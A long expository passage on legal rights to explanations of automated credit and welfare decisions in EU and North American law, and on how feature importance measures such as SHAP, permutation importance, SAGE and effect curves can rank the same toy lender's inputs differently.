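The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for loans because Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the decision. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

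The directive's terms "logic" and "effects on the decision" suggest that the lender owes both a general account and reasons in each case. But the directive doesn't specify what either should contain. Górski lists what could count as an explanation, from a notice that the lender used AI to the complete mathematics. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably look to *Dun & Bradstreet* for guidance.

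The AI Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including those used to assess people's credit or their eligibility for benefits.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. It must include the system's general logic, what its designers optimised it for and the relevance of its different parameters. This is the clearest requirement for whole-model information in EU law. Such documentation would have recorded that the health software discussed earlier predicted cost instead of illness. Providers don't have to give it to the public, but national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request it through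 the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

Article 13 requires that deployers receive instructions covering the system's limitations, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and how to interpret its output. A welfare office buying a fraud model could use them to find out for which people the scores are unreliable.

Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a caseworker is involved, so it fills much of the gap that Metikoš identified in 2023, when the draft Act contained no such right. However, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already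 grant a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs credit scoring instead.

In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the AI Act's main high-risk duties, including Articles 11 and 13 (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

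It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It lies outside the postponed sections, so under *Article 113* it should have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A benefits claimant could argue that the right already exists, while an agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

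The amended Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private company that never significantly changes its model might never have to comply. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their systems change.

A company subject to these duties still has to choose an explanation method that fits them. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to match methods to duties. A legal expert on the team coded each duty by who receives the explanation, what it covers (one output, the system or its overall behaviour), and whether it comes before or after the decision. The team then rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model and stability. A formula combines the relevant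 ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1.

The ratings are a weak basis for choosing a method. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates, which the team revised after reading the literature, and the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the final scores don't prove compliance. The coding of the duties is more useful, because it rules out some methods regardless of their accuracy. For example, SHAP scores for one applicant can't satisfy Article 11, and a ranking of inputs can't satisfy Article 86.

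### Reasons, warnings and model checks in North America

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives an applicant who is refused credit the right to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and telling the applicant that her score was too low is not enough. This duty does not require the lender to describe its model to her.

Yet choosing the reasons can require data about other applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just qualified, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

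The two methods produce different letters for Dana. The approved applicants closest to the toy lender's threshold score 0.40 and have a missed payment and a low income but no recent move. Dana did no worse than they did on payments and better on income, so the first method lists only her move. Across all 1,000 applicants, missed payments add an average of 0.10 to the score, but Dana's added 0.20. The second method would therefore also list her missed payment, although a clean record would not have got her the loan.

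In criminal sentencing, the leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that the trial judge had violated his right to due process by considering his score from COMPAS, because the developer kept its method secret and he couldn't check the score's accuracy. The court rejected the appeal. It noted that he could check the information about him that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

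The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to warn that the developer keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings concern the tool's behaviour over many people, but they don't explain it. A judge learns that the score may be biased, but not how large the bias might be or which inputs might cause it.

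In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with a shorter, less detailed document, SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the change. It says banks should test models during development, check that they are conceptually sound, compare their outputs with actual outcomes and monitor them in use. The bulletin doesn't mention explainability, though a summary of how a model uses its inputs could help a bank check conceptual soundness.

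The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". It therefore doesn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, although lending laws still apply. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. They left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

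Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a wider scope. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and have people independent of the developers review them. These duties produce evidence about whole models but do not give a refused borrower an explanation.

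### Whether people are owed a justification instead

Górski argues that much of this effort fails to give refused borrowers what they need. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply while the recipient learns nothing useful. His criticism covers aggregate weights as well as individual attribution scores. He notes that a model might give income half the weight in general, while credit history decides one applicant's case.

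Górski's alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the result, but she doesn't have to describe the mental process that led her there. She also can't simply report an expert witness's conclusion. Górski thinks a bank should treat a credit score the same way, by giving the applicant the facts of her case, the legal and contractual rules and a chain of reasoning that she can dispute.

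This account of what Dana needs is persuasive. "Recent move: 0.50" gives her a number but doesn't explain why eight months at an address should count against her. If the lender had to justify that rule, she could challenge the justification. The evidence that people can't use technical explanations is weaker. The studies Górski describes in most detail involved tax specialists and lawyers, and the lawyers struggled with text in which software had highlighted the important passages. Loan applicants reading a short list of factors might do better or worse.

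A justification can be convincing and false. Suppose a missed payment made no difference to the toy lender's decision, but the lender writes to Dana that it values a reliable payment record and refused her because she missed a payment. The letter is clear, she did miss the payment, and the policy sounds reasonable. She could not discover from the letter or her file that the stated reason is false, and the lender has an interest in choosing the reason that sounds best.

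A supervisor or court can discover the problem only with evidence of how the model behaves, such as the lender's decisions on similar applicants or an accurate description of the model's formula. They will need this evidence more if lenders automate the letters. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. The 2026 guidance in the United States would not cover a language model used this way.

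An honest justification also needs evidence about the whole model. Under the European guidelines that Górski relies on, an organisation should explain why the categories of data it used are relevant and include any statistics behind the profile. To defend the 0.50, the lender would need to show that recent movers default more often, which it can't do from Dana's file.

Górski's argument is compatible with this. It concerns what companies owe consumers, and he accepts that developers use technical explanations to look for errors and bias. He also wants the justification to be available to supervisory bodies. But a supervisor who receives only the justification is in much the same position as Dana, who has a plausible letter but cannot tell whether it describes the lender's policy.

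## Computing importance rankings and effect curves

A supervisor who suspects that the lender's letters misstate its policy can ask for a description of the model. The lender will usually offer a ranking of the model's inputs by importance, or an effect curve, which plots the average score as one input changes.

Most importance measures remove an input and track how the model's behaviour changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks these measures down into three choices: how to remove the input, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to combine the results into one number per input. For the toy lender, the choice of behaviour matters more than the choice of method. Its supervisor could track the score, the decision, or the error, which is the gap between the score and what the borrower went on to do.

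### Shuffling one input

A fitted model needs a value for every input, so an analyst can't simply delete one. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, scrambles the input instead:

1. Run the model on every case and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one column of the data, so that each person keeps their own record except for one input, which now comes from somebody else at random.
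3. Run the model again, without retraining it, and record the new average error.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one.

For n people and input j, the formula is

importance of j = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for person i, yᵢ is that person's actual outcome, and L measures the error, for instance as the squared difference between the two.

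Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a similar measure called "model reliance". They divide the error after scrambling an input by the error before, so a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, they average over every possible pairing of one person's value with another person's record.

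Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. A high figure supports the claim that staff must record the input correctly. It can also reveal an input that the model shouldn't have, such as the later rulings in the police example. But it doesn't prove that the lender needs the input, because a model retrained without it might recover most of the accuracy from the other inputs. Fisher and colleagues treat retraining as a separate measure, since it compares two models and doesn't show how much either one relies on the input. A low figure is more useful to a critic, because if scrambling an intrusive input barely raises the error, the lender would lose little accuracy by giving it up.

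An analyst can also shuffle an input and record how much the score or decision changes. This method doesn't require outcomes, so it suits the toy lender, whose records don't yet include repayments.

Shuffling payment history gives half the applicants a different value, and each of their scores moves by 0.20. Income works the same way, with a move of 0.10. For the address input, 0.02 × 0.98 of the applicants lose a recent move and 0.98 × 0.02 gain one, so 0.0392 of them get a different value. The mean squared changes in the score are:

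- missed payment (M): 0.50 × 0.20² = 0.020
- low income (L): 0.50 × 0.10² = 0.005
- recent move (A): 0.0392 × 0.50² = 0.0098

Measuring importance by changes in decisions gives a very different result. Only recent movers reach the threshold of 0.50, so shuffling the address values changes the decision for everyone whose value changes, which is 3.92% of people, or about 39 in 1,000. Shuffling payment history or income never changes a decision. A supervisor could use this result against a lender that blames its decisions on missed payments in its letters.

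When inputs are correlated, shuffling also creates combinations of values that almost no real person would have. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a test for importance scores that are unreliable for this reason.

### Sharing a score among the inputs

The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a group's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is already playing. Each player receives their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. To explain a model's score, the analyst treats the inputs as players and the gap between one person's score and the average score as the winnings. The analyst treats an input that hasn't joined yet as unknown and averages the model's output over the values other people have for it.

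The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in group S are known, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The order matters when inputs work together. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes/no facts, here relabelled P, Q and R:

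score = P + Q + 10PR + 10QR

Suppose P, Q and R are all 1 for some person, and an unknown fact counts as 0. R adds nothing if it joins first, because it counts only alongside P or Q. It adds 10 if it joins second and 20 if it joins last. R's average over the six possible orders is 10, and P and Q average 6 each. The three averages add up to the person's score of 22.

The toy lender's model is a plain sum, so the order makes no difference. Each input contributes its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. For Dana, the contributions are:

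- missed payment: 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = +0.10
- income: 0.10 × (0 − 0.50) = −0.05
- recent move: 0.50 × (1 − 0.02) = +0.49

Added to the average score of 0.26, they give her 0.80. These are her SHAP scores.

Exact calculation is much harder for a black box because the number of groups doubles with each additional input, so most software samples only some of them. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a way to calculate the values exactly in a reasonable time.

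To rank inputs, analysts usually drop the minus signs from each input's individual SHAP scores and average them over the dataset, which gives the mean absolute SHAP score. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who use explanation tools. All ten relied on these rankings somewhere in their work, often to check that the top inputs were the ones they expected.

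Payment history moves every applicant's score up or down by 0.10, so M's average absolute contribution is 0.10. By the same reasoning, L's is 0.05. The address input contributes 0.49 for the 20 recent movers and −0.01 for the other 980 people, so its average absolute contribution is 0.02 × 0.49 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0196.

The mean absolute SHAP score measures how far an input typically moves a model's score from the average. A developer could use it in technical documentation to support a statement about which inputs drive scores across the population. However, it combines the size of an effect with how common the effect is. *Explainable AI for Trees* found that, in a model of death risk fitted to 14,407 people, some medical tests ranked low overall but had very large effects for a few individuals. The toy lender's address input is an extreme case of this, and other ways of aggregating the SHAP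 scores would make it easier to spot.

### One lender, three rankings

The calculations so far put the three inputs in three different orders.

| Measure | M | L | A | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP score, explaining the score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0196 | M, L, A |
| Mean squared change in the score after shuffling | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0098 | M, A, L |
| Share of decisions changed by shuffling | 0 | 0 | 3.9% | A, then M and L tied |

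All three rankings are correct, but they differ because they measure different things. The input that determines every refusal comes last in the ranking by SHAP scores.

SHAP itself does not cause this. If the analyst shuffled each input and averaged the absolute change in the score instead of its square, the results would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.0196, the same as the SHAP figures. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, so a rare change of 0.50 ranks above a common one of 0.10. The analyst could also run SHAP on the decision, coding a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0. The mean absolute SHAP scores would then be 0 for M, 0 for L and 0.0392 for A, which matches the shuffling result for decisions.

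Sovrano and colleagues rated exact SHAP 5 out of 5, their top rating, both for naming only inputs that influence the output and for leaving out only those that don't. SHAP deserves that rating as an explanation of the lender's score, but someone who read the same ranking as an explanation of refusals would be badly misled.

The threshold is also part of the policy, and no summary of scores can reflect it. Suppose the lender starts refusing people at 0.40 instead of 0.50. It now also refuses anyone with both a missed payment and a low income, another 245 people. Shuffling either of those inputs now changes 24.5% of decisions, and shuffling the address changes only 2.9%, although the model and its SHAP ranking haven't changed. When an agency works down a ranked list, the decision depends on whether a person is near enough to the top, so the analyst has to rank everyone again after each shuffle.

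Explaining decisions helps, but attribution scores don't show what would reverse a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refused applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded 23%. They computed SHAP scores for the refusals rather than for the predicted risks. When they considered only loan amount and income for one applicant, each input scored 0.5, and improving either would have secured the loan. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to improve both, but each score stayed at 0.5. Someone monitoring those scores would not have noticed that the lender had become stricter.

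Analysts should state whether a summary explains the model's score, decision or error before computing it, because an analyst who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering ranking. If a company reports only a SHAP ranking of scores, a supervisor can ask for the same calculation on decisions, which requires no new data except the threshold.

Analysts also need to state the scale of the output. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) explains a model of who earns over $50,000 in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to only about 5%. An input that changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount can therefore matter a lot to people near a threshold and very little to others.

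### Sharing out accuracy

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides up the model's predictive performance instead of its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to a different v(S): the average error when everyone gets the mean prediction, minus the average error when the model knows only the inputs in S. In practice, their software estimates the result by sampling:

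1. Pick a past case at random, and start from the average prediction, as though nothing were known about the person.
2. Reveal the person's inputs one at a time in random order. Fill in the hidden ones with other people's values, and average the model's outputs.
3. After each input, record how much the error fell.
4. Repeat for many cases and orders, and average the results for each input.

To try this on the toy lender, we have to invent outcomes. In the first scenario, the scores are exactly right, so 80% of people like Dana would default. In the second, recent movers default no more often than other people with the same payment record and income, so the extra 0.50 is a mistake. The table shows both error-based measures, using squared error.

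| Scenario | Measure | M | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are right | Permutation importance | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| Scores are right | SAGE | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 |
| The 0.50 is a mistake | Permutation importance | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0 |
| The 0.50 is a mistake | SAGE | 0.010 | 0.0025 | −0.0049 |

When the scores are right, SAGE values are half the permutation values, because SAGE replaces a hidden input with an average over many people's values, while shuffling inserts one wrong value. The SAGE value for address is 0.50² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0049. The three SAGE values add up to 0.0174, the model's total improvement over giving everyone the average score.

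When the 0.50 penalty is a mistake, permutation importance for the address input is zero. Shuffling moves the unjustified penalty from 20 people to 20 others, so the average error stays the same. A reader could easily take the zero to mean that the model ignores addresses, although they decide every refusal. SAGE does detect the damage. Without the address input, everyone's score would be too high by 0.01, which adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the average squared error. With it, 2% of scores are too high by 0.50, which adds 0.02 × 0.50² = 0.005. The address input therefore increases the error by 0.0049.

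SAGE could support the claim that an input improves or worsens the accuracy of predictions. But the toy lender would struggle to produce the evidence, because it refuses every recent mover and so never learns whether they would have repaid. No borrower with a known outcome is a recent mover, so both measures would give the address input a zero in either scenario.

Dividing a model's error among its inputs can also reveal problems that begin after the model enters use. In one test, *Explainable AI for Trees* took a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The mistake was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the SHAP plot of one room's contribution to that error clearly showed when it began.

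The case for SAGE over plain shuffling (permutation importance) is less clear. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random groups of inputs and measured how closely the models' performance correlated with the total importance of their inputs. On a German credit dataset, the correlation was 0.957 for both methods. On their four other datasets, it was slightly higher for SAGE, by 0.003 at most. For an ordinary credit model, permutation importance, which takes less computation, may therefore give much the same ranking. Analysts shouldn't automatically use either ranking to choose which inputs to keep, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the Shapley rules don't by themselves guarantee a good choice of subset.

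### Drawing an effect curve

A partial dependence curve shows the average output when everyone has the same value of one input. To find one point, the analyst sets that input to the chosen value for every person, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, the other inputs of person i)

Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve. An input with only two values gives two points. Lighthouse computed these for gender by scoring all of Rotterdam's training cases as men and then as women.

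| Input set for everyone | Average score if no | Average score if yes | Refused if no | Refused if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2% | 2% |
| Low income | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2% | 2% |
| Recent move | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 100% |

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output would change if only one input changed. It could support a claim that a model penalises people for their language or address, because it gives the direction and size of the effect. It doesn't show how many people the effect applies to.

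Accumulated local effects, or ALE, make smaller changes. The analyst divides an input's range into intervals and considers only the people in each one. For each person, the analyst runs the model with the input at the top of the interval and again at the bottom, then averages the differences. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve:

ALEⱼ(x) = Σ (1/nₖ) Σ [ f(zₖ, others) − f(zₖ₋₁, others) ] − constant

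Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, nₖ is the number of people in it, and the outer sum stops at the interval containing x. The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Apley designed the method for correlated inputs, where partial dependence may rely on combinations of input values that rarely occur.

Suppose the toy lender records the number of months at an address, and the model still adds 0.50 below 12 months. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a medical prediction method, uses 20 intervals that each hold about the same number of people. With 1,000 applicants, that is 50 per interval, so the first contains all 20 recent movers and 30 other people. For each of these 50, the score at the top of the interval is 0.50 lower than at the bottom. The difference is zero in every later interval. The ALE curve therefore falls by 0.50 across the first interval and then stays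 flat, but it can't show where in that interval the penalty ends. A partial dependence curve with a point for every month would show the drop at 12.

ALE estimates how the output changes, on average, as the input rises through its range, using at each point only people who already have roughly that value. This supports a narrower claim than partial dependence does, such as "among people with about a year at their address, a few more months lowers the score". Apley calculates that, with 50 points or intervals, partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs of the model as ALE.

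A flat curve of either kind doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. Apley considers a model that multiplies two inputs, each averaging zero. If the inputs are independent, both kinds of curve are flat for each input, even though the output depends entirely on the two inputs. An importance measure such as the mean absolute SHAP score would show that both inputs matter, which is a good reason to compute a ranking alongside the curves.

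### Direction, fairness and causes

Importance rankings usually don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, because the calculation removes the signs. If the toy lender's model subtracted 0.20 for a missed payment instead of adding it, M would still have a mean absolute SHAP score of 0.10 and a mean squared change of 0.020. In the pneumonia project, a ranking with asthma near the top would have looked sensible to most doctors, but it would not have shown them that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

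A ranking also can't show whether an input's effect is fair, so it can't settle a discrimination complaint. Covert and colleagues point out that, depending on how the analyst fills in hidden inputs, race can score zero even if the model relies on postcodes correlated with race. Other ways of filling them in can produce the opposite error, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that SAGE may credit inputs that the model never uses.

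A high rank can be just as hard to interpret. The toy lender's score and decision rankings are the same whether recent movers are bad borrowers or ordinary ones. Error-based measures can distinguish the two cases, but only relative to the recorded outcome. In the health-cost case, an input could have ranked high simply because it predicted spending well. Even an input that accurately predicts the right outcome may be unlawful to use, as language may be in Dutch welfare investigations.

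Finally, these measures show what causes the system's decisions, but not what causes events outside it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the causes of a computer's decisions are relatively easy to establish, because anyone with access can change an input and observe the result. Changing values in the lender's records, however, can't show whether moving house makes people default.

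## Choosing the people over whom the model is summarised

The lender's formula adds 0.50 for a recent move wherever the applicant lives, but the importance of that input depends on how many applicants have moved. Suppose one branch serves a university town where 30% of applicants have lived at their address for less than a year. Missed payments and low incomes are as common there as elsewhere. For a yes/no input in a formula like the lender's, the mean absolute SHAP score is

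weight × 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of people for whom the answer is yes. Across the whole lender, the address input scores 0.0196, as before, and ranks last. At the branch it scores 0.50 × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and ranks first, although the model is the same.

An analyst who uses SHAP chooses two sets of reference data, the people whose scores are averaged and the people they are compared with. The second choice can matter as much as the first.

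| People averaged | Compared with | M | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | Each other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0196 |
| Branch applicants | Each other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Branch applicants | All 1,000 applicants | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| The 980 accepted | Each other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The 20 refused | Each other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The 20 refused | The 980 accepted | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

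The refused applicants have all moved recently, so comparing them with each other gives the address input a score of zero, even though it is the reason for every refusal.

The choice of comparison group also changes the explanation in more realistic credit models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to her worse score. Compared with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies, and who used 27% of their available credit on average, her credit use contributed most.

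The choice isn't always this important. *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. That would hold for two random halves of the lender's applicants, but not for the branch's applicants and the lender's applicants as a whole.

### Approval, monitoring and litigation

Training data suit a developer who wants to know what the model could have learned and from whom. They represent applicants poorly, because lenders usually see repayment only for the loans they made. In the toy lender's case, the training data would leave out every recent mover. The Rotterdam investigation had a milder version of this problem. Lighthouse averaged its results over the city's training data, which included few young people, so the averages might have been different for the 30,000 people the city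 actually scored.

Someone deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how it will treat the people it will be used on. Recent applicants, including those refused, are usually the best available sample. But they leave out people who never applied, perhaps because they had heard that the lender turns down recent movers. If 10% of adults in the lender's area had moved within the year, the address input would score 0.09 among everyone who might apply, almost as high as payment history. Few lenders have full records on people who never applied. An alternative is to invent cases, as Koriche and Bounia do by drawing each input independently from a stated distribution, but some of those cases will match no possible applicant.

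A court judging past refusals needs a summary that covers everyone who applied during the disputed period and uses the version of the model in place at the time. The most useful comparison is between refused and accepted applicants. A lender defending itself might prefer to summarise only its accepted customers, which would give the address input a score of zero even though every figure was correct. The other side therefore needs the underlying cases, or at least the right to have the summary recomputed on a different group. The choice of group can greatly change the result. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes an analysis of US mortgage applications in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a large influence among applications for large loans.

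For monitoring, the natural choice is each month's applicants, but the summary can then change because either the model or the applicants changed. If the share of recent movers rose from 2% to 12%, the address input would go from last place to first, and a supervisor might conclude that the lender had changed its model. To tell the two causes apart, the lender can keep a fixed set of cases from the time of approval and run the current model on them every month. The summary of this set changes only if the model does, so a change that appears only in the summary of new applicants comes from the applicants. The supervisor should care about changes in the applicants as well as in the model, since in this example the lender would now be refusing 12% of applicants instead of 2%.

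Borrowers can take years to default, so the lender can't wait for outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring shifts in the distribution of attribution scores instead. This can detect new kinds of applicants, but if recent movers began to default more often and the mix of applicants didn't change, the scores would stay the same.

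In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) trace a shift to particular cases by looking for those whose removal from one dataset would bring its importance scores closest to the other's. At the branch, these cases would probably be some of the recent movers. However, the method averages importance over many accurate decision trees, so it describes the prediction task rather than the lender's own model.

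A change in the population can also make a good explanation bad. "The lender approves everyone" is correct for 98% of applicants overall but only 70% at the branch. Li proves a general version for explanations used as predictors. If an explanation's average error is at least δ higher than the model's within some group, and their overall errors differ by at most ε, then replacing a fraction λ of the population with people from that group makes the explanation's overall error exceed the model's by at least λδ − ε. Li describes the model as robust to the same shift, but the proof only limits the change in the model's error to λ times the largest possible error, which is at least as large as the guaranteed gap between the two errors. The theorem therefore shows that the explanation can become less accurate than the model, but not that the model stays accurate.

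### People who do not exist

Shuffling one input mixes facts from different people. This does no harm with the toy lender, whose inputs are independent and whose formula is a plain sum. But real inputs are often correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's outputs for them are guesswork, but those outputs still count towards the ranking.

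Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs whose true effects they knew. Five had equal effects, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression gave the correct order. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, a common combination.

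A simpler simulation shows how a random forest goes wrong. The outcome depended on one input, and a second, irrelevant input was closely correlated with it. Shuffling paired high values of one with low values of the other, a combination that was rare in the training data. Each tree then relied on the nearest training cases, and some of these matched on the irrelevant input instead of the relevant one, so the forest's output changed when the irrelevant input did. A ranking with this fault could make a lender appear to rely on an input that barely affects any real applicant.

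A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic cases to hide discrimination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and some versions of SHAP generate, so the explanations show no sign of bias.

One remedy is to retrain the model without the input, which answers a different question, as the previous section explained. Another is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do this in four steps:

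1. Convert each input to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve.
2. Predict the input of interest from the others.
3. Shuffle only the part that the prediction misses.
4. Convert the result back to the original scale.

Restricted shuffling keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. If the dependence between the inputs has a mathematical form called a Gaussian copula, the artificial people also have the same distribution as real people. However, restricted shuffling measures only what an input adds to the others, so an input that closely duplicates another can look unimportant.

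### A postcode flag that the model ignores

Suppose the lender's records also contain a postcode flag that happens to equal A for every applicant, perhaps because all the recent movers live in one new housing development. The model doesn't use the flag. Ordinary shuffling gives the right answer, because shuffling A changes 3.9% of decisions and shuffling the flag changes none. Restricted shuffling gives both inputs a score of zero, because people with the same flag all have the same A.

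SHAP requires a similar choice whenever it fills in an unknown input. Interventional SHAP draws values from everyone in the reference data. Conditional SHAP draws only from people who match the person being explained on the known inputs. The two methods agree when inputs are independent, as in the toy lender's original data, but the flag makes their results differ.

| Version of SHAP | Dana's score for A | Dana's score for the flag | Mean absolute score, A | Mean absolute score, flag |
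|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.49 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.245 | +0.245 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

In the conditional version, learning either fact about Dana reveals the other. Whichever fact is added first gets the full 0.49 and the second gets nothing, so each averages 0.245 over all orders.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that conditional SHAP always splits credit equally among exact duplicates, so each of m duplicates gets 1/m. When they added redundant inputs to a malware dataset without changing the detection models, the inputs the models used lost credit, closely following this formula. A lender could therefore make a sensitive input look less important just by listing more columns that duplicate it.

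Conditional SHAP can also give an input that the model ignores a positive value in one population and a negative value in another. Suppose the flag no longer matches A exactly. At one branch, 30% of all applicants but 60% of those with the flag have moved recently. At another, the figures are 30% and 10%. For a flagged applicant, conditional SHAP gives the flag +0.075 at the first branch and −0.05 at the second, although the flag doesn't affect anyone's score at either.

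### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right in general. Interventional SHAP is true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, while conditional SHAP shares credit among inputs that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

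They tested the first claim on loans from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each version of SHAP, then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was bound to favour the interventional ranking. They used logistic regression, for which an interventional score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting an input to its average.

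The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40. The model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and sharing credit within the group identified some that it had missed. This would suit a biologist looking for genes to study, but not a supervisor asking what a lender's model uses.

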